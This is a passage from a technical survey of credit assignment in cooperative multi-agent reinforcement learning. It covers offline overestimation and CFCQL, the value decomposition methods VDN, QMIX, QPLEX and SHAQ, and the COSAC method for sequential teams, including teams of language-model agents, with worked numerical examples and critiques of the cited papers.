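COMA's critic learns from episodes that the current policies produce. If it overestimates an action, the agents take that action more often, and the new episodes bring the estimate down. With a fixed log, the agents cannot try the action and collect new episodes, so the error stays.

The error can also grow during training. The usual target for Q(s, a) is r + γQ(s′, a′), where a′ is the joint action the new policy would take in the next state. Because policies favour actions with high predicted values, a′ is often an action that the critic overestimates. Suppose every step gives a reward of 1 and γ is 0.9, so the true value is 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. If the prediction for a′ is always 1 too high, the estimate converges to 19, the solution of Q = 1 + 0.9 × (Q + 1). If the prediction is always 12% too high, each round multiplies the previous estimate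 by 0.9 × 1.12 = 1.008 before adding the reward, so the estimate grows without limit.

Larger teams make this more likely, because a log of a given size covers a smaller share of their joint actions. *Counterfactual Conservative Q Learning for Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Shao, Qu and colleagues, 2023) shows the effect in a task with only five agents and three states, where QMIX's value estimates grew exponentially when trained on 1,000 recorded samples without any correction.

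An analyst who only wants to divide credit within the logged team can prevent this growth by training the critic on recorded returns, as Xu and colleagues do. But the second step of the recipe still requires the critic to predict values for joint actions that may be missing from the log.

### Penalising one agent's unseen actions at a time

CQL, the offline learner described earlier, deals with overestimation by lowering the predicted values of actions that are rare in the log. The simplest extension to a team treats all the agents as one and penalises whole joint actions. Shao and colleagues propose a gentler version called CFCQL, which adds this penalty to the critic's training loss:

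α × { Σ λᵢ × [average Q with agent i's action redrawn] − [average Q of logged joint actions] }

For each agent i, CFCQL redraws the agent's action from a distribution that favours high predicted values, and takes the teammates' actions from the log. The weights λᵢ add up to 1 and are larger for agents whose new policies differ more from their logged behaviour, and α sets the overall strength of the penalty. For a row in which both robots lifted, CFCQL can lower the predictions for "wait, lift" and "lift, wait", while the joint penalty can also lower the prediction for "wait, wait".

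The joint penalty becomes much too strong in large teams. Suppose each agent's new policy always takes an action that the agent took in half of the logged rows, so the action's new probability is 2 times its logged probability. The penalty on the team's value is proportional to this ratio minus 1. The joint penalty multiplies the agents' ratios, which gives 2⁵ − 1 = 31 for five agents and 2¹⁰ − 1 = 1,023 for ten. CFCQL averages over the agents instead, which gives 2 − 1 = 1 for any team size.

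Shao and colleagues prove that both methods can prevent overestimation if α is large enough, but only CFCQL's guarantee on the final policy does not weaken as the team grows. They assume that every agent took each of its actions with at least some minimum probability in every state, which is a much weaker requirement than having every joint action well represented in the log.

In a comparison of the two penalties on 16 logs from four StarCraft battles, CFCQL won more games on all 16. The table shows win rates for two of the battles, along with the results of imitating the log.

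| Log | CFCQL | Joint penalty | Imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five against six, expert | 84% | 1% | 82% |
| Five against six, mixed | 76% | 1% | 21% |
| Six against eight, expert | 70% | 0% | 60% |
| Six against eight, mixed | 49% | 1% | 27% |

Agents trained with the joint penalty almost never won on these four logs. They did better in the other two battles, winning 58% and 92% of games on the expert logs and 67% and 17% on the mixed ones. One of those battles also had five agents, so team size alone doesn't explain the failures. CFCQL's advantage over imitation was small on the expert logs, where copying already works well, and much larger on the mixed ones. Two other offline learners also did well on the mixed log of the five-against-six battle, winning 76% and 78% of games.

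A cautious critic is useful for choosing actions but gives biased credit. Difference rewards compare a logged joint action with one in which a single agent acts differently, and CFCQL deliberately lowers the predictions for such alternatives. If the penalty reduces Q(wait, lift) from 4 to 1, robot 1's difference reward becomes 9 instead of 6. Shapley values add another problem, because many coalitions have several absent agents, and CFCQL doesn't directly penalise joint actions in which several agents change at once.

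### When correct credit leads to bad joint actions

Even with a perfect critic, a team can do worse if every agent acts on its own credit at the same time. In the narrow aisle described earlier, the team earns 10 if one robot lifts alone, 8 if both lift and nothing if neither does. When both lifted, either robot could have raised the reward to 10 by waiting while the other lifted. But if both learn to wait, the reward drops from 8 to 0.

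Ordered advantages do not rule this out. Suppose each robot in the aisle lifts 90% of the time, for an average reward of 8.28, and a filter keeps every action with a positive advantage, taking robot 1 first. The filter keeps robot 1's action only when robot 1 waited. It keeps robot 2's action only when exactly one robot lifted, and in the log that was robot 1 as often as robot 2. After imitating the selected actions, robot 1 always waits and robot 2 waits half the time, so the average reward falls to 5.

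Xu and colleagues prove that their filter cannot make a team worse if the critic is accurate and the selected actions remain beneficial on average after the agents earlier in the order have changed their policies. The second assumption fails in the aisle example, though Xu and colleagues consider it plausible when policies change only moderately.

In *Coordination Failure in Cooperative Offline MARL*, Tilbury, Formanek and colleagues (2024) study this kind of failure in games simple enough to solve exactly. One agent chooses a number x and the other a number y, and the learning algorithm has access to the true reward function. Each agent improves its number assuming its teammate acts as it did in the log. Several leading offline methods update policies this way, including the version of CFCQL for continuous actions.

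In the first game, the reward is x × y, so the agents should choose numbers with the same sign. Suppose both currently choose 0.5, and the algorithm learns from a row in which x was 1 and y was −1. The best response to a negative y is to lower x, and the best response to a positive x is to raise y. A step of size 1 moves x to −0.5 and y to 1.5, and the reward falls from 0.25 to −0.75.

Over a whole log, the direction of learning depends only on the average of each agent's recorded actions. Tilbury and colleagues drew a log of actions uniformly between −1 and 1, and by chance the averages were −0.02 for x and 0.04 for y. Even these small offsets from zero pushed x up and y down from all three starting points they tried, towards ever lower rewards.

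In a second game, the reward is −(x − y)², which is highest when x and y are equal. Each agent moves to its teammate's average action in the log. If the averages are 1 for x and 3 for y, x moves to 3 and y moves to 1, leaving them as far apart as before.

More varied data can make the problem worse. A third game has the reward

−(x² + y²) − 4x²y² + 5xy

which is highest, at about 0.56, when both agents choose 0.61 or both choose −0.61. If the log is centred on the first of these peaks and has no spread, the agents learn the right answer. If the recorded actions have a standard deviation of 1, both agents settle on about 0.24 and earn only 0.15. With a log centred on zero, they always end at zero, however much data there is. Varied data helps a critic to learn the values of different joint actions, but this way of updating policies can waste that knowledge.

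The same update can go wrong during ordinary training if the algorithm keeps reusing old episodes. In the first game, the agents took worse paths as the store of old data grew, but new episodes eventually corrected this.

When the log is fixed, Tilbury and colleagues suggest favouring rows whose joint action is close to what the current policies would do, so that each agent responds to something its teammate might still do. This solved the third game even when the data was widely spread, and they report that it also helped on two logs of a simulated running robot controlled by two agents. The solved games have only two agents and a single step, and the closeness of two joint actions is harder to measure when each consists of many numbers.

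## What VDN and QMIX say about contribution

Value decomposition methods build the team's critic from one learned function per agent. After training, each agent's function gives a number for each of its actions. The differences between an agent's numbers measure a kind of contribution in VDN, under conditions that an analyst can check, but not in QMIX.

### A condition on choices

VDN, short for value-decomposition networks, adds the agents' functions together:

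Q_tot(h, a) = Q₁(h₁, a₁) + Q₂(h₂, a₂) + … + Qₙ(hₙ, aₙ)

Here hᵢ is what agent i has observed and done so far. Training moves the sum towards the team reward plus the discounted value of the best joint action at the next step. The individual functions have no targets of their own, and Sunehag and colleagues do not require any of them to be a value function for any particular reward.

The sum is largest when each of its terms is largest, so each robot can compare its own two numbers and take the better action, without a search through every joint action. The agents' individual best actions together form the team's best joint action, a property researchers call the individual-global-max condition.

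A sum is not the only function that meets the condition. QMIX feeds the agents' numbers into a mixing network, which outputs the team's value:

Q_tot = f(Q₁, …, Qₙ; s), where raising any Qᵢ never lowers Q_tot

Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues (2020) explain in *Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* how QMIX ensures that the team's value never falls when an agent's value rises. The mixing network, which combines the agents' values, has no negative weights. Separate networks compute those weights from the state, so the mixing can change from one state to the next. A large enough mixing network can approximate any monotonic function, including a sum.

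The individual-global-max condition depends only on which of each agent's numbers is largest. The two robots do best when both lift, so the condition holds whenever each robot's number for lifting is higher than its number for waiting. For example, a robot's numbers for lifting and waiting could be 4 and 0, 5 and −1, 1 and 0, or 1,000 and 0. Rashid and colleagues note that, strictly speaking, an agent's function in VDN is a utility, not a value, because it does not estimate an expected return by itself.

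### What the additive fit measures

Wang, Ren and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Understanding Cooperative Multi-Agent Q-Learning with Value Factorization*, derive a formula for the numbers that VDN's sum produces when it fits its targets as closely as possible. If every agent sees the state, the formula is

Qᵢ(s, aᵢ) = [average target when agent i takes aᵢ] − (n − 1)/n × [average target overall] + wᵢ(s)

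The offsets wᵢ(s) can be any numbers that sum to zero across the agents. The formula assumes that the agents chose their actions independently when the log was recorded, and that each agent had some chance of taking every action available to it.

For the robots, the target is the reward. Suppose each robot flipped a coin, which makes the average reward 4, and that the offsets are zero.

| | Average reward | Half of the overall average | Fitted number |
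|---|---|---|---|
| Robot 1 lifts | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| Robot 1 waits | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Robot 2 lifts | 7 | 2 | 5 |
| Robot 2 waits | 1 | 2 | −1 |

The effect of lifting instead of waiting is 4 for robot 1 and 6 for robot 2. Adding the fitted numbers gives the additive model's joint values from earlier: 9 when both lift, 3 when only robot 1 lifts, 5 when only robot 2 lifts and −1 when both wait.

Like ratings from line-ups, VDN's credit for an agent depends on which other agents were in the data and how they behaved. If robot 2 lifts 90% of the time, the average reward is 9.2 when robot 1 lifts and 3.6 when robot 1 waits, so robot 1's effect rises from 4 to 5.6.

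Logs that combine several stages of training break the independence assumption, even if the robots chose independently at every stage. Suppose both robots lifted 10% of the time in the first half of a log and 90% of the time in the second. Robot 1's average reward is then 8.56 when it lifts and 0.72 when it waits, because it mostly lifts in the rows where robot 2 lifts too. The formula would subtract these averages and give an effect of 7.84. The best additive fit still gives 4, so an analyst with such a log should fit the sum rather than subtract the averages.

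### The link to the Banzhaf value

Like line-up ratings, VDN's fitted effects equal the Banzhaf values when each agent flips a coin to decide whether to act or wait, and waiting counts as absence. For example, if three agents earn 1 when all of them act and 0 otherwise, each agent's effect is 1/4, and the additive fit predicts that the full team earns 1/2 instead of the actual 1.

The effect depends on the participation rate. If each of the three agents acts with probability p, the effect is p², the chance that both teammates are acting. Averaging p² over all rates from 0 to 1 gives 1/3, which is each agent's Shapley value. In any such game, an agent's Shapley value is its effect averaged over all participation rates, with every agent acting at the same rate. A log normally has only one rate, so one additive fit does not generally give Shapley values.

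### Offsets between agents

Because of the offsets, only the differences between the values of one agent's actions carry information. Adding 100 to both of robot 1's numbers and subtracting 100 from both of robot 2's leaves every joint value and every choice unchanged. When both robots lift, their numbers become 104 and −95 instead of 4 and 5, and neither pair shows how to divide the team's reward.

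Wang and colleagues disregard the offsets because they don't affect choices. They see a benefit in the factor (n − 1)/n because, if every joint action earns the same reward, each agent receives an equal share of it, whereas the counterfactual advantage would give each agent zero. But the shares are equal only if the offsets are zero, and fitting the sum does not make them zero.

An agent's numbers can also rise because of what it observes, even if it contributes nothing. According to *Diversity Through Exclusion (DTE)* (2023), the credit VDN gives an agent depends on how well the agent's state and action predict the team's return. Suppose only robot 2's camera shows whether the crates are light, and the team earns 10 with light crates and 2 with heavy ones, whatever robot 2 does. Robot 2's numbers will be 8 higher when the crates are light. Its numbers for lifting and waiting will still be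 equal, so the difference between them correctly shows no contribution.

Sunehag and colleagues give a more favourable example, in which two agents fetch items in a maze and the team earns 3 points for each pick-up and 5 for each delivery. In a recorded game, each agent's function mostly rose before that agent's own pick-ups and deliveries, although training used only the team's points. Each reward in this task came from one agent's action, and the agents shared one network, which limits the offsets. The example supports reading VDN's numbers as credit in similar tasks, but gives little evidence about tasks in which agents earn a reward jointly.

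### A safe 7 or a risky 8

Rashid and colleagues use a game with two steps to show how an additive fit can mislead a team. At the first step, agent 1 chooses between a safe state and a risky one. At the second, both agents choose A or B. In the safe state they earn 7 whatever they do. The risky state has these payoffs:

| | Agent 2 chooses A | Agent 2 chooses B |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 chooses A | 0 | 1 |
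| Agent 1 chooses B | 1 | 8 |

With uniformly random data, the average payoff in the risky state is 2.5. An agent averages 0.5 when it chooses A and 4.5 when it chooses B, so the formula gives −0.75 for A and 3.25 for B. The fitted value when both choose B is 3.25 + 3.25 = 6.5, but the true payoff is 8. Since 6.5 is less than the safe state's payoff of 7, agent 1 chooses the safe state and the team gets 7 instead of 8.

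The additive fit ranks the actions in the risky state correctly but gets the size of the payoff wrong, and agent 1 needs the size to compare the two states. In the experiment, VDN trained on 5,000 episodes of random actions and learned a value of 6.51 for the best joint action in the risky state. QMIX learned 8.00, and its agent 1 chose the risky state.

The original conference paper, *QMIX* (2018), also gives results for agents that learned separately from the team reward. In the risky state, each learned about 0.5 for A and 4.5 for B, a difference of 4, which is the same difference VDN's formula gives. With independent random data, adding the agents' functions therefore shifts all of an agent's values equally and doesn't change the effect credited to its actions. A version of QMIX with a linear mixing network learned 6.58, so QMIX needed non-linear mixing to get the payoff right.

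### Why QMIX's numbers are not credit

QMIX can represent the robots' rewards exactly, because lifting always earns more than waiting. Suppose robot 1's number is 2 for lifting and robot 2's is 4, with 0 for waiting. The mixing function

f(Q₁, Q₂) = Q₁ + Q₂ + Q₁Q₂/2

then gives 10, 2, 4 and 0, as it should. Now multiply robot 1's numbers by 100 and let the mixing function divide them by 100 before doing anything else. The joint values stay the same, both robots still choose to lift, and the training loss is unchanged. But robot 1's number for lifting is now 200 beside robot 2's 4, where before it was 2 beside 4.

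No one could tell from a log which version is right, because they make the same predictions about everything the log records. VDN doesn't have this problem, since a plain sum cannot undo the multiplication. QMIX's numbers can also be stretched unevenly, and by different amounts in different states, so averaging them over many steps doesn't help. Only the ranking of each agent's own actions stays the same. Liu, Xing and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Value Decomposition with Greedy Marginal Contribution Computation*, likewise say that the credit from mixing networks is not interpretable.

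The joint value is a better source because training compares it with data. An analyst can change one agent's action, pass the resulting agent values through the mixing network, and subtract the new joint value from the original. For robot 1, this gives Q_tot(lift, lift) − Q_tot(wait, lift) = 10 − 4 = 6, the correct difference reward, in both versions. The same subtraction with VDN gives 9 − 5 = 4, because a sum of individual values cannot represent the robots' joint bonus.

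This requires keeping the mixing network, which the agents don't need after training. As with any learned critic, the joint action with one agent's action changed must also be well represented in the log. In a task with several steps, the targets assume that the team takes its best joint action from the next step onwards. The difference therefore measures what an action contributes if the team plays as well as it can afterwards, which the team in the log may not have done.

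### Payoffs that monotonic mixing cannot represent

In the narrow aisle, the two robots obstruct each other. Robot 1 should lift if robot 2 waits, but wait if robot 2 lifts. A monotonic mixing function would need robot 1's number for lifting to be above its number for waiting in the first case and below it in the second, which is impossible in a single state. With equal amounts of data on each joint action, the closest monotonic fit is:

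| | True reward | Best monotonic fit |
|---|---|---|
| Both lift | 8 | 9.33 |
| Only robot 1 lifts | 10 | 9.33 |
| Only robot 2 lifts | 10 | 9.33 |
| Both wait | 0 | 0 |

When both robots lift, each one's true difference reward is 8 − 10 = −2, but the fitted values give 0, so the credit doesn't reflect the obstruction. Each robot also has a higher number for lifting, so both lift and the team earns 8 instead of 10.

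A poor fit can still lead to the right choice. Rashid and colleagues change the 0 in the risky state to a 2, so that each agent should choose A if the other does. The best monotonic fit replaces the 2 and both 1s with 1.33 but keeps the 8, so the team still chooses correctly.

*QPLEX* (2020) uses a harder test, in which two agents each have three actions. The team earns 8 if both take the first action, −12 if only one does and 0 if neither does. When the data come from random play, the first action earns −5.33 on average and each of the others earns −4, so agents following an additive fit avoid the first action and the team earns 0.

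QPLEX meets the individual-global-max condition without requiring monotonic mixing. It starts from the value V of the best joint action and subtracts something for every agent that departs from it:

Q_tot(s, a) = V(s) + Σ λᵢ(s, a) × Aᵢ(s, aᵢ)

Aᵢ is 0 for agent i's best action and negative for its other actions. The weights λᵢ must be positive but can depend on the whole joint action, which makes the extra flexibility possible. In the test, V is 8, and we can set Aᵢ to −1 for the second and third actions. If only one agent chooses one of these actions, a weight of 20 gives 8 − 20 = −12. If both do, weights that add up to 8 give 8 − 8 = 0. *QPLEX* reports learned joint values within 0.2 of the true payoffs.

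The joint value is now right, but the agents' parts are no easier to interpret. When both depart, weights of 4 and 4 give the correct total, but so do 1 and 7. Liu and colleagues argue that such flexible functions are also hard to learn in large teams, because the number of joint actions grows exponentially with team size.

Their own example is a pair of robot arms that earn R if both grip an object and lose P if only one does. Suppose each arm stays idle with probability p. Gripping has the higher average payoff only if

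R/P > (2p − 1)/(1 − p)

If each arm is idle half the time, any positive R is enough. If each is idle 90% of the time, R must be more than eight times P. The mix of behaviour in the log can therefore change both the size and the sign of an agent's average effect.

### Shapley values built into the critic

Wang, Gu and colleagues (2021), in *SHAQ*, try to make the agents' numbers meaningful by giving them a definition from game theory. They define the marginal contribution of agent i's action to a coalition C as

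Φᵢ(s, aᵢ | C) = max Q(s, a_C, aᵢ) − max Q(s, a_C)

where both maximums are over the actions of C's members. The Markov Shapley value averages this over coalitions with the usual Shapley weights. For the robots, lifting gets the usual Shapley values of 4 and 6, and waiting gets 0. The definition therefore extends the ordinary Shapley value to single actions and to tasks with many steps.

The SHAQ algorithm doesn't calculate these contributions. It assumes that each agent's value has the form

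Qᵢ = wᵢ × Q_tot − bᵢ

where every wᵢ is positive, no bᵢ is negative, and the ratios bᵢ/wᵢ add up to zero. Non-negative numbers can add up to zero only if they are all zero, so every bᵢ must be 0. For the best actions, SHAQ sets wᵢ to 1/n, which gives each agent an equal share. The robots would receive 5 and 5 instead of 4 and 6, and an agent that contributed nothing would receive as much as the rest. Wang and colleagues defend the equal split as "extremely fair" to agents that all perform optimally, but it contradicts their own definition.

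The training loss doesn't enforce the equal split. When all agents take their best actions, it compares the sum of their values with the target, as VDN does, so values of 5 and 5 fit a target of 10 no better than 9 and 1. Only the other actions get an additional learned factor.

The condition that Wang and colleagues state, superadditivity, also does not guarantee that no group of agents would do better by leaving. Superadditivity means that two separate groups never lose by merging. Suppose a job worth 6 requires robot 1's ramp and a trolley from either robot 2 or robot 3. Merging groups never reduces the total, so the condition holds, and the Shapley values are 4, 1 and 1. If the robots are paid these values, robots 1 and 2 receive 5 between them, but they could earn 6 by themselves.

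Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *An Axiomatic Framework for Reinforcement Learning in Open Multi-Agent Systems*, take a different approach and do not average over coalitions at all. They turn the Shapley axioms into constraints on training and call the result a Shapley Machine:

- For efficiency, they adjust each agent's reward and add a penalty so that the agents' values add up to the team's.
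- For linearity, they train towards a weighted mixture of returns that look different numbers of steps ahead.
- For symmetry, they design the networks so that relabelling the agents only relabels their values.

Wang and colleagues state that values satisfying these constraints are Shapley values. The efficiency constraint shows why this doesn't follow. In its simplest form, with returns that look one step ahead, agent i's value Vᵢ(s) has the target

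r − Σ [Vⱼ(s) − γVⱼ(s′)] + γVᵢ(s′)

where the sum runs over the other agents. Moving the other agents' values to the left side gives the same equation for every agent: the values must add up to the reward plus the discounted sum of the next values. If both robots always lift, V₁ + V₂ = 10 is all that the equation requires. Linearity adds nothing in a task with one step, since every mixture of returns is the same. Symmetry gives 5 and 5 if the network cannot tell the robots apart, and leaves the split open if it can.

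Shapley's theorem concerns a rule that assigns credit in every game, and the axioms determine that rule by relating the credit it assigns in different games. The Shapley Machine has data only from the games its teams play, and it never learns what a smaller coalition would earn.

A variant called the Banzhaf Machine drops the efficiency constraint and, in the version tested, gives every agent the full team reward. The two robots would then each learn a value of 10, although their Banzhaf values are 4 and 6.

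Both variants can be useful for training. Wang and colleagues tested them through interaction rather than on logs, in simulated hunts and StarCraft battles where the algorithm did not control some teammates. One variant or the other usually learned best. Efficiency generally helped, but it could weaken performance with unfamiliar types of teammate. These results measure how well the teams played, not whether the values matched known contributions.

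### Two findings about fixed logs

Wang, Ren and colleagues found that additive critics can fail badly on a fixed log. Lee, Lee and Zhang (2026) found in *A Recipe for Stable Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* that additive critics were stable, while values grew exponentially with mixing networks. The two findings concern different failures, so they don't contradict each other.

The first comes from the sum's inability to fit its targets. Suppose the robots earn 1 at each step as long as at least one of them lifts, and the task ends with no reward if both wait. Let y be the target when the task continues. Three of the four joint actions have target y and the fourth has 0. With coin-flip data, the additive fit predicts 1.25y when both lift, because it counts both lifts as helpful although one would have been enough. That prediction then enters the next round's targets:

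new value = 1.25 × (1 + γ × old value)

With γ = 0.9, each round multiplies the old value by 1.125, so the estimate grows without limit, although the true value is 10. This happens when γ is above 0.8, the same threshold as in a two-state example where Wang and colleagues prove that the values diverge.

The outcome changes if the log comes from a team that already plays well. If each robot lifts 90% of the time, the prediction when both lift is only 1.01y, and the estimate settles at about 11.1. In a related result, Wang and colleagues prove that the additive method has at least one stable solution that gives the best policy if the data keep coming from the current policies with little enough exploration. They also prove that methods able to represent every function satisfying the individual-global-max condition converge to the correct values if the log contains every joint action.

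The second failure comes from how a mixing network learns. Lee and colleagues trained critics on expert data from a simulated ant-like robot controlled by two agents. VDN and separate critics for each agent remained stable, but with a mixing network the values and the training loss rose by orders of magnitude. They attribute this to the mixing network's slopes, which can turn a small error in one agent's number into a larger error in the team's value. That error then enters the next target and also affects the policies.

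To fix this, they divide the gap between prediction and target by the typical spread of the predicted values in each batch. This limits the size of the training steps without changing which predictions fit best. The values then stayed bounded, and the team performed about as well as in the expert data.

| | Wang and colleagues | Lee and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Learning method | Q-learning, with targets based on the best predicted joint action | Actor-critic, with targets based on the learned policies' actions |
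| Critics | VDN, QPLEX and QTRAN, another flexible method | VDN, monotonic mixing, separate critics and one central critic |
| Data where instability appeared | Uniformly random actions | Expert behaviour |
| Main tasks | A two-state example and nine StarCraft battles | Four tasks with continuous actions |
| Source of the failure | The sum cannot fit the targets | The mixing network amplifies errors |

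Wang and colleagues used StarCraft logs of everything a VDN team had recorded during training, including its early mistakes. VDN did poorly when trained from scratch on these logs, while QPLEX and QTRAN did much better. Lee and colleagues found that VDN was stable on expert data and that its policies stayed close to the recorded behaviour. The theory also predicts that additive critics will behave well in similar conditions. The guarantee for flexible critics doesn't cover expert logs, because they leave out many joint actions. It also assumes that each round of fitting succeeds.

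The two papers also agree on more than the stability results suggest. After normalisation, the mixing network was best or second best in 17 of 24 configurations across Lee and colleagues' four main tasks, while VDN's performance levelled off. All the critics did about equally well on the original StarCraft tasks, but the mixing network did better on the harder second version. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that agents interact fairly weakly in most of these benchmarks, which makes the benchmarks easier for an additive critic. Additive critics remain in use. *Value-Guidance MeanFlow for Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Pang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) trains on fixed logs with a VDN-style critic and reports results comparable to the leading methods.

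Normalisation makes a mixing network's joint value safer to use, but it doesn't make the agents' numbers unique, so robot 1's number could still be 2 or 200.

Lee and colleagues motivate mixing networks with the two-step game. They describe the risky state's payoffs as non-monotonic, but the payoffs they list, 0, 1, 1 and 8, are monotonic. B is always the better choice, because it raises the payoff from 0 to 1 if the other agent chooses A and from 1 to 8 if the other agent chooses B. Rashid and colleagues use the same table as their example of a monotonic one. The game shows that summing the agents' values can undervalue cooperation, but not that a mixing network can handle tasks in which an agent's best action depends on its teammates' actions. The monotonic network that Lee and colleagues use cannot represent those tasks exactly.

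## Teams that act in order, including language-model agents

So far, the two robots have chosen their actions at the same time, but in many teams the members take turns and see what earlier members did. For example, one language model may write a plan and another may turn it into code. An agent in such a team affects the reward through its own work and by changing what later agents do.

### Direct and indirect effects

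Suppose robot 1 now chooses first, by coin flip, and robot 2 sees the choice. Robot 2 lifts 75% of the time when robot 1 lifts and 25% of the time when robot 1 waits. The rewards are the same as before. The table shows the average reward for each combination of robot 1's action and robot 2's response.

| | Robot 2 responds as it would to a lift | Robot 2 responds as it would to a wait |
|---|---|---|
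| Robot 1 lifts | 8 | 4 |
| Robot 1 waits | 3 | 1 |

The total effect of lifting instead of waiting is 8 − 1 = 7. The direct effect is the change in reward when robot 1 acts differently but robot 2 responds as before, which is 4 − 1 = 3. The indirect effect is the further change when robot 2 responds to the lift, which is 8 − 4 = 4.

If we change robot 2's response first, the indirect effect is 3 − 1 = 2 and the direct effect is 8 − 3 = 5. Both splits add up to 7. They differ because the robots earn a joint bonus, and the effect of whichever change we make second includes more of it.

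The total effect is easier to estimate than the split. If robot 2 always copied robot 1, the log would contain only rewards of 10 and 0. Lifting would then have a total effect of 10, but no row would record the reward when robot 1 lifts alone.

Even estimating the total effect requires knowing why robot 2 acted. If both robots were following a signal missing from the log, the rows would look the same even though robot 1 had no influence on robot 2. The log therefore has to record what each agent saw before it acted.

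### How COSAC works

Deshmukh and colleagues designed COSAC for teams in which K agents act once each, in a fixed order, and share one reward. It extends the aristocrat utility to such teams by giving agent k the credit

Aₖ = E[R | a₁, …, aₖ] − E[R | a₁, …, aₖ₋₁]

The first term is the average reward just after agent k acts, and the second is the average just before, both taken over what the remaining agents would do. In the example, the average reward is 4.5 before anyone acts and 8 after robot 1 lifts, so robot 1's credit for lifting is 3.5. If robot 2 then lifts, its credit is 10 − 8 = 2.

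These are ordered advantages like those computed for teams of robot arms, but here the task sets the order, so the analyst doesn't have to choose one arbitrarily. Deshmukh and colleagues prove that, among baselines that depend only on earlier agents' actions, the second term gives the smallest average squared credit after averaging over later agents' actions.

To estimate the two averages, COSAC fits one ridge regression to a batch of recorded runs:

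R ≈ φ₁(a₁) + φ₂(a₂) + … + φ_K(a_K)

Each agent has one coefficient per action. Without the ridge penalty, this method is the slate pseudoinverse. With a large log and a tiny penalty, the coefficient for lifting exceeds the coefficient for waiting by 4 for one robot and by 6 for the other.

Replacing R with this sum simplifies the credit. The agents before k have already acted, so their terms are the same in both averages and cancel. What remains is

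[φₖ(aₖ) − average of φₖ under agent k's policy] + Σ [average of φⱼ after aₖ − average of φⱼ before aₖ]

where the sum runs over the later agents j. The first bracket is the direct effect and the sum is the indirect effect. Robot 1 lifts half the time, so the direct effect of its lift is 4 × ½ = 2. The lift raises robot 2's chance of lifting from 50% to 75%, which adds 0.25 × 6 = 1.5. The total is 3.5, as it should be.

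A longer chain has too many possible continuations to average over exactly, so COSAC samples L continuations from the later agents' current policies and scores them with the regression. This requires computing time but no new rewards from the environment.

COSAC updates the agents in the order they act. When it updates agent k, that agent and all later ones still have the policies that produced the batch, so their continuations need no importance weights. The alternative, reweighting for every earlier update, can add a lot of variance.

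### Errors in COSAC's credit

The additive regression gave robot 1 the right credit despite the robots' joint bonus. This is because an unpenalised regression of this form always reproduces the average reward after each of the first agent's actions, provided that the later agents behave as they did in the log. The same guarantee does not hold for robot 2, because the regression estimates the value of its lift as 6 whatever robot 1 does, when the true value is 8 if robot 1 lifts and 4 if robot 1 waits. Robot 2's estimated credit is therefore 1.5 instead of 2 after robot 1 lifts, and 4.5 instead of 3 after robot 1 waits.

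Deshmukh and colleagues bound this bias by the sum of two terms. One measures how much the regression's error changes when the agent changes its action. The other is the regression's largest error multiplied by how strongly the agent's action shifts later agents' behaviour. Both are zero if the regression fits the true rewards exactly.

They also bound the variance, taking the actions in the batch as given:

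2(1 + m)R²ₘₐₓ / (λ + Nκ) + 4m²B² / L

Here m is the number of later agents, Rₘₐₓ is the largest possible reward, λ is the ridge penalty, N is the number of runs, κ measures how well the batch covers the agents' actions, and B limits the size of the coefficients. The first term comes from noise in the rewards and the second from sampling continuations. To keep the second term equally small, an agent with nine later agents needs 81 times as many continuations as an agent with one.

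The bound is weaker when coverage is poor, because κ can then be very small. The ridge penalty sets the coefficient of any action that never appears in the batch to zero, and nothing indicates that this value was produced without any data on the action.

### Tests of COSAC

Deshmukh and colleagues first tested the credit estimates directly on simulated teams. They knew the teams' rewards and policies, so they could calculate every agent's credit exactly. Each agent had four actions and each batch had 16 runs. With 16 agents and additive rewards, COSAC's mean squared error was about 30 times lower than that of giving every agent the shared reward, and 46 times lower than that of importance weighting.

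However, COSAC's regression is well suited to additive rewards. Its error rose to 0.92 with four agents and pair effects as large as the individual effects. This was still lower than the error of C3, a method that reruns the team, which was 1.76.

Better credit assignment helped learning mainly in larger teams. Averaged over several interaction strengths, the loss relative to the best policy with two agents was 0.125 for COSAC and 0.116 for the shared reward. With ten agents, it was 0.102 for COSAC and 0.125 for the shared reward. The indirect term helped only when earlier actions strongly influenced later ones. Otherwise, a version with only the direct term did as well or slightly better.

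Another test used a reward that no sum of individual terms can represent. Two agents each picked one of four numbered actions, and the team earned 1 if both numbers were odd or both were even, and −1 otherwise. Adding a term for every pair of actions raised the share of variation the regression explained in new data from 18% to 64% and reduced the squared error in the second agent's credit from 1.74 to 0.64. With two agents, 16 pair terms cover the entire reward table. Ten agents with four actions each would need 720 pair terms, and those would still miss effects that involve three or more agents.

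The remaining tests trained small language models. Four agents answered ten science questions in turn, and each could see the others' earlier reasoning. When the team was rewarded for agreeing on the right answer, the average shortfall from a perfect reward during training was 17% lower with COSAC than with the shared reward. When each agent was rewarded for its own correctness, the two methods ended at similar levels.

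In a coding team, a planner, an implementer, a reviewer and a finaliser worked on ten programming tasks. Because free-text messages don't come from a short list of actions, COSAC grouped each agent's messages by similarity and treated each group as one action. The shortfall was 61% lower than with the shared reward, but one task accounted for 81% of the gain, and without it the reduction was 24%. Both methods reached the same final reward in 22 of 30 paired runs, and the overall difference just missed statistical significance at the 5% level (p = 0.051). The coding result is therefore much weaker evidence for COSAC than the tests with known credit.

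### What COSAC needs besides a log

Although COSAC is a training method, an analyst can use parts of it on a fixed log.

| Step | What it needs besides the recorded actions and rewards |
|---|---|
| Ridge regression | Nothing, once any text has been sorted into groups |
| Cancelling earlier agents' terms | Nothing |
| Direct effect | The probabilities of the agent's alternative actions at that point |
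| Indirect effect | The later agents' policies, to generate their responses |

For the two robots, the analyst can estimate the missing policies by counting how often robot 2 lifts after each of robot 1's actions. Counting doesn't work for language models because the same long text almost never appears twice, so the analyst needs the original models and prompts, or a good substitute, to generate continuations. If a provider has withdrawn a model, the log alone may be enough to estimate the direct effects but not the indirect ones.

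The theory also assumes that nothing happens in the environment between the agents' turns. If an agent searches the web or runs a program, sampling the later agents' text is not enough, because their text depends on what the search or program returns.

### Methods that pay for extra runs

Other methods measure credit by running part of the team again. They differ in what replaces the agent's work.

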